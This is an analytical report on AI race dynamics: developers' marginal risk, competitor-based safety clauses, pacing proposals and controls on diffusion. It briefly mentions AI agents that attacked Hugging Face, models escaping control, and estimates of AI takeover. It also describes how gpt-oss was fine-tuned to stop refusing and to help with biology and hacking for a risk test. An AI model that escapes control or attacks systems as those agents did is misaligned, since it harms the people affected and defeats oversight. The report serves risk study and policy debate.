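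Secrecy also makes defence harder. Independent cryptographers can't judge how serious the weaknesses are without the method, and an organisation that doesn't know which algorithms are affected can't tell which of its systems to fix first. Changing the cryptography protects only what people send afterwards. If the weaknesses let someone read encrypted messages, a government that has recorded other countries' traffic for years could still read whatever it collected before the change.

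## What one developer's advance or release adds to total risk

Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in internet cryptography, so if either company had never existed, the other would probably still have found some. This makes it hard to say how much risk either company added. The usual measure is marginal risk, which compares the actual world with one where the developer did not make the advance or release and everyone else reacted to its absence. Nobody can observe that second world, so every estimate includes a guess about what others would have done.

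Without a particular advance, the first dangerous system may arrive later, after more safety research. Followers may take longer to build their own, because they have less to copy. Rivals may test more carefully if nobody is about to overtake them. But defenders also lose what they would have learned from the new system, such as which software flaws to fix.

Suppose a leader would reach a dangerous level in January, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. If it holds back, a less careful follower gets there in June. Suppose also that the first developer to arrive ends the danger from everyone else. If the follower's chance of catastrophe in June is 8 percent, the leader's advance has a marginal risk of minus 2 percentage points. If five more months of safety research lower the follower's chance to 4 percent, the marginal risk is plus 2 points. The leader's system is equally dangerous in both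 cases, so we couldn't tell which case is real by testing it.

Releases raise the same problem. If a developer publishes a model's weights five months before a competitor would have published an equally capable model, attackers get five extra months to use it. At a hazard of 0.4 percent a month, that adds about 2 percentage points of risk. If a rival also skimps on testing its next system to keep up, adding 1 point, and security teams use the model to fix flaws early, removing 1.5, the marginal risk is 1.5 points. A test of the model's hacking skills would help estimate only the 2 points from the attackers' extra time.

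### Three developers

Suppose three developers each have an 80 percent chance of building a system that could kill everyone, and each such system has only a 10 percent chance of being safe. Assume that these chances are independent, and that the first system decides everything, because an unsafe one kills everyone and a safe one prevents later disasters. The total risk is the chance that anybody builds such a system, multiplied by the chance that the first one is unsafe:

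(1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 = 0.992 × 0.9 = 89.3 percent

If each system is a separate danger instead, each developer has a 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent chance of causing the disaster, and people survive only if all three avoid it:

1 − 0.28³ = 97.8 percent

| Developers | Total risk if the first system decides | Added by the last developer | Total risk if each system is a separate danger | Added by the last developer |
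| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 72.0% | 72.0 points | 72.0% | 72.0 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points | 92.2% | 20.2 points |
| 3 | 89.3% | 2.9 points | 97.8% | 5.6 points |

The developers are identical, so each of the three can correctly say that its own marginal risk is only about 3 points, or 6 if the dangers are separate, because the other two would probably cause the disaster without it. The three marginal risks add up to about 9 points in the first case and 17 in the second, which leaves some 80 points that no developer would count as its own.

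If each system poses a separate danger, this gap nearly disappears when the systems are fairly safe. For example, if each system had a 99 percent chance of being safe, the total risk would be 2.4 percent and each developer would add 0.8 percentage points, a third of the total. If the first system built determines the outcome, each developer still adds only about 3 percent of the total risk, however safe the systems are, because there is a 96 percent chance that at least one of the other two would have built a system anyway.

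Shared causes of failure also make marginal risk look small. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the technology itself is flawed and every system is unsafe, and that otherwise every system is safe. The total risk is then 89.3 percent, but each developer adds only 2.9 points. This is true even if no developer can protect the world from the others. A low marginal risk may mean only that the technology is so dangerous that one developer is enough to cause a catastrophe.

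All these figures assume that the remaining developers would carry on as before. In Gan's main scenario, when one of three developers leaves, the other two race less hard, and that alone lowers the risk by 22 points.

### Why the risk has no fixed shares

It is tempting to ask what percentage of the risk comes from frontier advances and what percentage from diffusion. The trouble is that followers and users can spread a dangerous capability only after somebody has created it. These invented figures give the chance of catastrophe with and without each cause:

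| | Capabilities don't spread | Capabilities spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No new frontier advance | 1% | 2% |
| New frontier advance | 4% | 12% |

The advance and the spread together raise the risk by 11 points, from 1 to 12 percent. Preventing only the advance would lower the risk by 10 points and preventing only the spread would lower it by 8, so the two reductions add up to more than 11. If a government has already prevented the spread, preventing the advance lowers the risk by only 3 more points. If it has already prevented the advance, preventing the spread lowers the risk by only 1 more point.

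The frontier's share is therefore from 27 to 91 percent, and diffusion's is from 9 to 73 percent. Seven of the 11 points exist only when both causes are present. Averaging over the two orders gives 59 percent for the frontier and 41 percent for diffusion. But, as with the two causes of racing in Gan's model, a government can't tell from the average how much risk either policy would remove, because that depends on which other policies will be in force.

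The share of a follower's progress that comes from diffusion does not measure how much diffusion adds to the risk. A follower that copied 80 percent of its recent progress might still have reached the dangerous level without copying, a year later, and been just as dangerous then.

Courts have faced a similar problem with asbestos. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. If none of the mines protected the worker, each company can argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, so each company's marginal contribution is zero. Some jurisdictions would hold all five companies liable anyway, and the same reasoning might apply to AI developers.

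### When a competitor is the baseline

Every estimate of marginal risk needs a baseline, which is the situation without the model. Suppose a new model scores 60 on a test of dangerous knowledge. People with a search engine score 20, the best model from 2023 scored 30, the company's previous model scored 52 and a competitor's current model scores 58. Depending on the baseline, the new model adds 40, 30, 8 or 2 points.

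Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research nonprofit, studied companies that use the last kind of baseline. Of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk, and promised to press the US government for regulation. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires the company, if it uses the clause, to confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase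 the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

Under its clause, Google DeepMind might relax its security against theft for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security. Microsoft and Amazon compared their models with tools and research already available. Meta counted a model as critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, that definition could exempt both of two equally dangerous models, since an attacker without access to one could use the other. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the definition.

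To use such a clause properly, a company has to know how capable the competitor's model is, how good its safeguards are, and how attackers would respond. Companies struggle to determine how capable even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger protections, it had not yet established whether the model needed them. A competitor may also keep its safeguards secret, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to underestimate them.

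Safeguards on other models still help when an unguarded model exists, because some attackers won't know about the unguarded model or be able to run it. Suppose 40 of 100 would-be attackers can use the unguarded model, while the other 60 try a better-known product whose safeguards stop 90 percent of them. Six of those 60 get through, so 46 attackers get help in total. If the better-known company weakens its safeguards to stop only half, 70 get help, even though its product is still better protected than the unguarded model. Attackers may also combine two models with different strengths.

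For loss of control, the argument for relaxing safety measures is even weaker. If one badly controlled system has a 1 percent chance of escaping, a second one like it nearly doubles the risk. Williams and colleagues point out that a regulator would hardly let an airline cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulation does compare new systems with existing ones, but it requires the new ones to be at least as safe.

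### What the companies' policies say now

Anthropic has since replaced its clause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic doesn't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

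Anthropic can still use marginal risk to justify going ahead when the industry's total risk is high. It must then publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if their marginal risk is small.

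Anthropic's new policy commits it to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has a significant lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless competitor, where pressure to cut safety is greatest in the race models. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but doesn't commit to it.

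OpenAI's clause may also change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework that contains the clause. OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework on September 1, when it concluded that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cyber capability.

A fixed baseline avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses alongside its older framework to meet its legal obligations, measures help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic gives 2023 as an example of a baseline year for novel weapons. With a fixed year, a model's score doesn't improve just because a competitor has released something dangerous. But the result no longer measures what one more release would change.

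### The gpt-oss test

OpenAI first tested how to measure the marginal risk of an open model under a worst-case attack with gpt-oss, whose weights it published in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain the model but couldn't build one like it from scratch.

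The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions and laboratory protocols containing errors inserted by another model. For hacking, they trained it on 264 challenges from security competitions.

The researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open-weight models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and with OpenAI's closed o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

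The hacking training achieved little. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or stopping too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to reach a 75 percent success rate. That many attempts might be feasible when searching published code for flaws, but would be hard to make unnoticed on a live network.

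OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company used these results to assess both absolute capability and marginal risk before release. On absolute capability, its internal safety group concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High" in either field. On marginal risk, OpenAI found that another open model already scored as well as gpt-oss, or nearly as well, on most of the biology tests.

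Wallace and colleagues retrained only gpt-oss, so their second finding rests on comparing that model at its most dangerous with competitors as their developers had released them. This probably overstated what gpt-oss added, which is safer than understating it. Other limitations may have led them to understate the added risk. The training dataset was small, and the researchers did not restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training. They also judged the risk by test scores alone, although a model that is easier to run or retrain could attract more attackers at the same score.

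A series of open releases could reach a dangerous level without any one of them being a big step. If that level is 20 points above today's best open model and each release adds 2 points, ten releases would reach it, though each would look like a small addition to the one before. Under a limit on marginal risk per release, a developer could split a larger advance into several releases, and total risk could rise faster when more companies make releases.

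The test is now mainly of historical interest. Less than a year later, the open-weight GLM-5.2 got about a third of the way through AISI's 32-step network attack.

### Whether a small addition is an excuse

Even an accurate estimate of marginal risk may be a poor reason to go ahead. If a virus laboratory were so careless that it had a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic, few people would excuse it on the grounds that a second laboratory was equally careless. Marginal risk wouldn't excuse it either, because when the monthly risk is this low, the second laboratory adds almost as much danger as the first. Biologists sometimes accept another laboratory working on a virus that several others already study, but Williams and colleagues note that those laboratories, unlike frontier AI developers, are under strict oversight.

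A similar objection is that there are so few frontier developers that each one's share of the risk is large. If ten companies together create a 10 percent risk of human extinction, an equal share is 1 percent each, which is far more than any other industry would be allowed to impose. The three-developer example partly answers this by showing that a developer's marginal risk can be much smaller than an equal share. Each developer there adds 3 percentage points, while a third of the total would be 30. But each developer gets the 3-point figure by assuming the other two will continue. If all three stopped, the risk would fall by 89 points. Developers who believed these numbers would have good reason to want an agreement that bound all of them, and judging each company separately makes that benefit easy to miss.

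Defenders of the leading companies reply that this misunderstands why those companies build AI. They say a careful developer builds advanced AI because it believes that doing so before a worse developer makes a good outcome more likely, not because it thinks it adds little harm.

In the three-developer example, suppose one developer has a 25 percent chance of making its system safe, the other two still have a 10 percent chance, and each is equally likely to finish first. If the outcome depends only on the first system, the total risk is 84.3 percent with the careful developer and 86.4 percent without it, so its marginal risk is about minus 2 percentage points. But if the extra competition cuts the other two developers' chances of safety from 10 to 5 percent, the total risk with the careful developer rises to 87.6 percent, and its marginal risk becomes about plus 1 percentage point.

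If each system is a separate danger, the careful developer adds 4.7 points of risk even if it has no effect on the other developers. Its case for going ahead therefore depends on a safe first system protecting people from later ones, and on its rivals not becoming much more reckless in response. It also has to be right that it is the careful one, and its rivals may believe the same about themselves.

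## Slowing the leader compared with slowing the spread

A careful developer usually defends its place in the race by pointing to what its rivals would do without it. A government can change what those rivals do, either by slowing the leading developers, so that dangerous systems arrive later and after more safety research, or by slowing the spread, so that followers and users wait longer for what the leaders already have. Either policy affects the danger from the leader's systems, the danger from the follower's systems, and the leader's head start, which limits how long the leader can wait without being overtaken.

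### The case for slowing the leader

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. A week later, the AI Futures Project proposed four rules that the United States could adopt without waiting for anyone else:

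- **Pause:** companies temporarily stop improving their best models, for example by spending all their computing power on outside customers.
- **Compute floors:** companies spend at least 70 percent of their computing power on customers and 25 percent on published safety research, which leaves 5 percent for capability research.
- **Model lag:** companies may use a model for AI research only some months after its training ended.
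- **Risk ceiling:** outside assessors estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government forbids anything above a set level, such as 1 percent a month.

In August the group considered the risk ceiling the best of these, if competent assessors existed. In its worked example, the ceiling cuts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75 to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. Both numbers are judgments. The group divides the remaining risk among three frontier companies subject to the ceiling, so the 40 percent seems to include no risk from a Chinese developer. It admits that 1 percent a month is an enormous risk to permit. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

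The usual objection is that China would win. The group replies that Chinese developers would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. If China still came close to overtaking, the United States could speed up again.

The group also argues that slowing down could lengthen the American lead. Suppose a leader is six months ahead but can't protect its files. If it races to a superhuman system, a thief copies the system on the day it is finished and the lead disappears. If the leader instead spends four months of its lead fixing its security, it finishes two months ahead. The argument depends on the security work succeeding in those four months.

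### Why late slowing can backfire

Gan tested similar rules in a scenario where a foreign follower keeps racing. The follower in this model slows down when the leader does, because it has less to copy, so the calculation already includes part of the AI Futures Project's argument. Two of the rules, the risk ceiling and the model lag, still raise the chance of catastrophe in this scenario. Without a follower, they lower it from 75 percent to 65 and 68 percent respectively.

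| Rule for the leader | Total risk | From the leader | From the follower | Shortest catch-up time | Total risk if danger lasts until each finishes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (full-speed race) | 80% | 67 | 13 | 9.9 months | 99% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 49 | 47 | 1.5 months | 99% |
| Model lag | 87% | 51 | 36 | 3.9 months | 97% |
| 25% for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 41 | 16 | 9.9 months | 99% |
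| Compute floors (5% for capability research) | 41% | 11 | 31 | 4.5 months | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 19 | 10 | 0 months | 94% |

The third and fourth columns split the total into percentage points, with some rounding. All danger ends when the first country finishes, except in the last column.

The risk ceiling and the lag fail because of when they slow the leader. At full speed, the leader takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability range and only three to cover the second, which accounts for three quarters of the hazard. When it finishes, the follower is still in the first half. A risk ceiling has little effect while the monthly hazard is low, then holds the leader back near the end. This gives the follower time to enter the dangerous half, helped by a large lead to copy from and much better AI for its research. By contrast, compute floors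 spread the delay over the whole period, and a pause at the start comes before either country has a very dangerous system.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If both stay dangerous until they finish, the risk is 99 percent under the ceiling, the same as in the race, and slightly lower under the lag. The follower then goes through the dangerous half under every rule, so delaying the leader no longer adds a new danger.

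The model also leaves out the AI Futures Project's main reason for slowing late. The group expects more capable AI to be much better at safety research, so a month near the end is worth more than a month at the start. Gan assumes that a month of safety research adds the same amount of knowledge at every level of capability. A real risk ceiling would also reward companies for choosing safer designs, but in the simulation they can only slow down and move computing power into safety. The size of the increase to 97 percent therefore deserves little weight. The mechanism behind the increase is more credible, and the AI Futures Project noticed something similar in August, when it warned that spending longer at low capability might be better if theft and distillation remained easy.

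By November the group had changed its recommendation. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares a rule that stops dangerous models at the last moment to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Thieves can also steal a company's algorithms before the company has built a model that an assessor would block. Nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe, so Westover expects assessors to approve such models under commercial pressure.

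The newer proposal limits computing power instead. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want companies to disclose how they use their computing power, with an independent auditor checking, and then to keep capability research below a cap. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the rapid acceleration of AI research by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent a takeover and want governments to use that year to negotiate something more durable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as about as good as lags or slightly better, and would ideally combine them, because caps slow research immediately while lags do more in the long run. Their ranking is close to Gan's but rests on different arguments.

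A company can also do more safety work without slowing down, by serving fewer customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that this alone cuts the risk from 75 to 51 percent when there is no foreign follower. In the table above, a simpler version cuts total risk from 80 to 57 percent and does not change the catch-up time. But it does not help if the follower must also finish, because the follower's own safety work stays as poor as before.

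### When only one company slows down

Most slowdowns so far have been voluntary and by one company at a time. In Gan's model of three equally capable developers, voluntary restraint by one developer achieves 27 to 30 percent of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. Without any restraint, each developer spends 50 percent of its computing power on capability research and the risk is 75 percent.

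| Research share of the restrained developer | Its rivals' share in response | Risk if one developer slows | Risk if all three slow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In the first row, the restrained developer removes nearly all of its own third of the hazard. That would lower the risk to about 61 percent if its rivals carried on as before. Their response lowers it by only four more points, and they might not slow down at all. In Gan's three-developer case, for small changes in speed, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times each developer's ordinary business and speed up if it is worth less.

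Anthropic has made the same point about itself. In a statement quoted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), the company said that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" but would not produce the wider deliberation that is missing. In September, Dario Amodei nevertheless called for a slowdown, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that a more capable group of agents with the same faults as those that attacked Hugging Face could have caused a catastrophe. He thought that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk.

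The plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, the governments of those countries would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

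Critics doubted that this amounted to much. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a model, are effective because the government can punish the bank. Anthropic had also not been worried enough to delay its stock market listing. Before the essay appeared, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune that companies' temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and still seemed to lack serious preventive controls.

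### The White House accord

On September 29, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor, and set up a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and does not address the speed of AI development.

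Gan concludes that the audits won't slow the race, because a developer still gains as much from going faster. They could make companies work harder on safety, but the 25 percent safety requirement described earlier lowers the risk only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also limits speed.

That conclusion follows almost directly from how Gan's model works. Its developers choose one research share at the start and keep it, so an auditor who finds a serious fault cannot delay a particular system. Real auditors might do so, even under an agreement with no terms about speed. How often they do will probably depend on whether a company can ignore them, and the signatories suggest only that turning the steps into law may make sense later.

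### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

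A day later, the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model behind the estimate slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic stopped one training run but not its research, so its staff and existing models can keep improving the methods that the run will use in January.

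A waiting period before a company may use a new model for AI research has a larger effect, because the company has to wait again with every new model. Anthropic is trying 14 days, and Amodei suggests that the law start with 60 to 90 days. Lifland's estimates assume that companies apply the rule throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
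| --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day waiting period | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates measure lost time but not what Anthropic did with it. Six weeks of work on security could matter more than the delay itself if it stops one theft of a frontier model. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic has good reason not to publish the details of its defenses.

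*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which contains the announcement, also outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from building its successors without people, and broader pacing of the frontier. Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would instead pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations then failed, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

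This reflects a disagreement about how hard it is to make AI safe. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland expects that to take many years of slower progress, and because this is far longer than the American lead, he thinks it would require an international agreement. If Amodei is right, slowing the leader alone could be enough.

### The case for slowing the spread

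Anthropic's paper on AI leadership in 2028 argues for controls on China. It says democracies have a large lead in computing power, because of their own industry and American export controls, but a much smaller lead in model quality. According to The Decoder, the company attributes the smaller lead to smuggled chips, Chinese use of data centers abroad, and distillation through thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce 4 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. If Anthropic is right, a government could widen the gap considerably just by enforcing existing controls and closing loopholes.

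The controls work on different parts of the follower's progress. Export controls limit its own research, because they leave it with fewer chips. Blocking distillation reduces what it can copy from models on sale, and protecting weights and algorithms prevents theft. The catch-up formula given earlier shows how much each kind of control is worth. Gan finds that, for small changes,

months gained from a 1 percent cut in own research ≈ 0.01 × raw lead

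months gained from a 1 percent cut in diffusion ≈ 0.01 × (catch-up time − raw lead)

With a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of twelve, a 10 percent cut in either diffusion or the follower's own research adds about 0.6 months. But the AI Futures Project estimates the raw lead at four to eight months. At four, cutting diffusion by 10 percent adds 0.8 months and cutting the follower's own research by the same amount adds 0.4. At eight, cutting diffusion adds 0.4 months and cutting research adds 0.8. Present estimates are too rough to show whether chips or secrets deserve more attention.

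Gan also simulated larger cuts in the full scenario, where the leader pauses for twelve months and the risk is 29 percent.

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time | Risk with the same 12-month pause | Risk if the leader pauses for as long as it can |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12.0 months | 29% | 29% |
| Growth of its research capacity halved | 13.3 months | 28% | 24% |
| Its own research 25% slower | 13.5 months | 28% | 24% |
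| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months | 25% | 18% |

Halving diffusion looks best, but Gan doesn't model what any of these changes would cost or whether a government could achieve them. Diffusion also includes much besides distillation. If distillation made up a third of diffusion, blocking it completely would still not halve diffusion.

Limits on open release work differently because they mostly affect users. An American limit would now do little by itself, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The best American one trails the best Chinese one by about three months, so people could still download something stronger than the models the law restricted. The US government has more influence over Chinese releases indirectly, by making American models harder to distill. That could delay the next open model without any rule on publishing, but how long depends on how much Chinese developers'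 progress depends on distillation, which is disputed.

### Objections to controls on spread

Controls on spread leave fewer governments and companies with the most powerful systems. In Gan's model a longer lead is always an advantage, because the only danger it includes is an AI catastrophe. But a government or company that nobody can match might also use its position to escape elections, courts or competitors, and slowing followers makes that easier. Anthropic responds that democracies should hold the lead. This helps only if the leading democracy can control its own companies and security services.

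Some critics suspect the companies' motives. The blog post *dario, please!* (2026) accuses Amodei of wanting to regulate open-weight models, punish distillation and get an antitrust exemption for the frontier companies. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports similar charges of regulatory capture against the July letter. A rule can be right even if a company has an interest in it, but it is useful to ask whom the rule burdens. Unlike a cap on capability research, which burdens the leaders, a ban on distillation burdens only their competitors, so a leader would support it whether or not it made anybody safer.

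The same blog criticizes Anthropic for restricting biological research with its models while hiring biologists and building its own laboratories. Broad limits do mostly affect harmless people. In the earlier example, ten of the 10,000 holders accounted for almost all the risk. Some of the others would have used the model to find a treatment or fix a security flaw, so a developer that can identify the dangerous users should restrict them first.

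Controls might also provoke the follower. A country that can't buy chips has more reason to build its own, and a government that expects to lose if development is slow may choose to race recklessly. The forecast for Huawei suggests that building an alternative takes a long time, but we can't infer from it how Chinese leaders would treat safety if they believed the United States meant to keep them permanently behind.

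### When the two policies help each other

Slower spread gives the leader more time, but most of the benefit depends on the leader using that time for safety. In Gan's scenario, halving diffusion lowers the risk by about 11 points. The weaker follower accounts for 4.4 of those points and the leader's longer pause for the other 6.9, so a leader that did not pause longer would lose more than half of the benefit.

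Controls on spread also make slowing down less risky. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States can take this risk because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI takes over more of the research, computing power increasingly substitutes for researchers, so a country with more of it could regain a lost lead quickly. The argument is weakest if export controls fail during a slowdown, a case Parrack considers. In Gan's scenario, equal computing power would cut the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 4.4 months.

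The policies can help each other in negotiations too. Gan models two governments that each decide whether to keep to a joint pause. In the example, each gets 2.5 if both keep to it and 1.0 if both race. A government that secretly resumes gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time and 1.0 if somebody does. If inspectors catch it with probability q, cheating is worth

3.2 − 2.2q

which is no better than 2.5 once q reaches 32 percent. Inspectors have to succeed before the follower catches up, so a shorter catch-up time requires more inspection, and neither government will pay more for inspection than it gains from the pause. With Gan's assumed payoffs and costs, the agreement stops being worthwhile when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. As chips accumulate, this happens in month 19. Halving the cost of inspection would extend the agreement to month 32.

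All of these periods would be shorter if the follower had more chips of its own. If only 41 percent of its progress came from copying, instead of 81 percent, and its initial speed were the same, the agreement would last two and a half months. If it had as much computing power as the leader, the two governments could not start an agreement. A joint pause may therefore be possible only because of export controls.

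Controls on the follower can also make an agreement harder to sustain. A follower that expects to do badly in an open race also expects a smaller share of power under an agreement that preserves its present position, so it has more reason to cheat. When Gan gives the leader 55 percent of the control in an open race instead of half, the required catch-up time rises from 6.9 to 8.9 months and the agreement ends in month 11. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months to its catch-up time at the start, though it would also slow the later decline. A measure that helped the leader this much could therefore shorten the agreement it was meant to protect. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei backs three bills to restrain China, including one on chip security, while also calling for cooperation with Beijing. In Gan's game,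 those two aims support each other only if the follower still has enough to gain from the agreement.

An agreement could offset this by giving the follower something it values. If both countries verifiably do the same amount of safety research during the pause, the chance of catastrophe falls for both, and in the example the agreement lasts until month 25 instead of month 19. The leader would not have to share any capability.

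Some ways of slowing the leader speed up the spread. Compute floors require companies to publish their safety research, and the AI Futures Project accepts that useful algorithms may leak with it. The floors also push companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers. That could lower prices and bring more users to the strongest model on sale, and give competitors more answers to distill. Gan's comparison includes no danger from users, so none of this counts against the floors there. A government worried about bioweapons as well as loss of control would have to pair the floors with stricter checks on who the new customers are.
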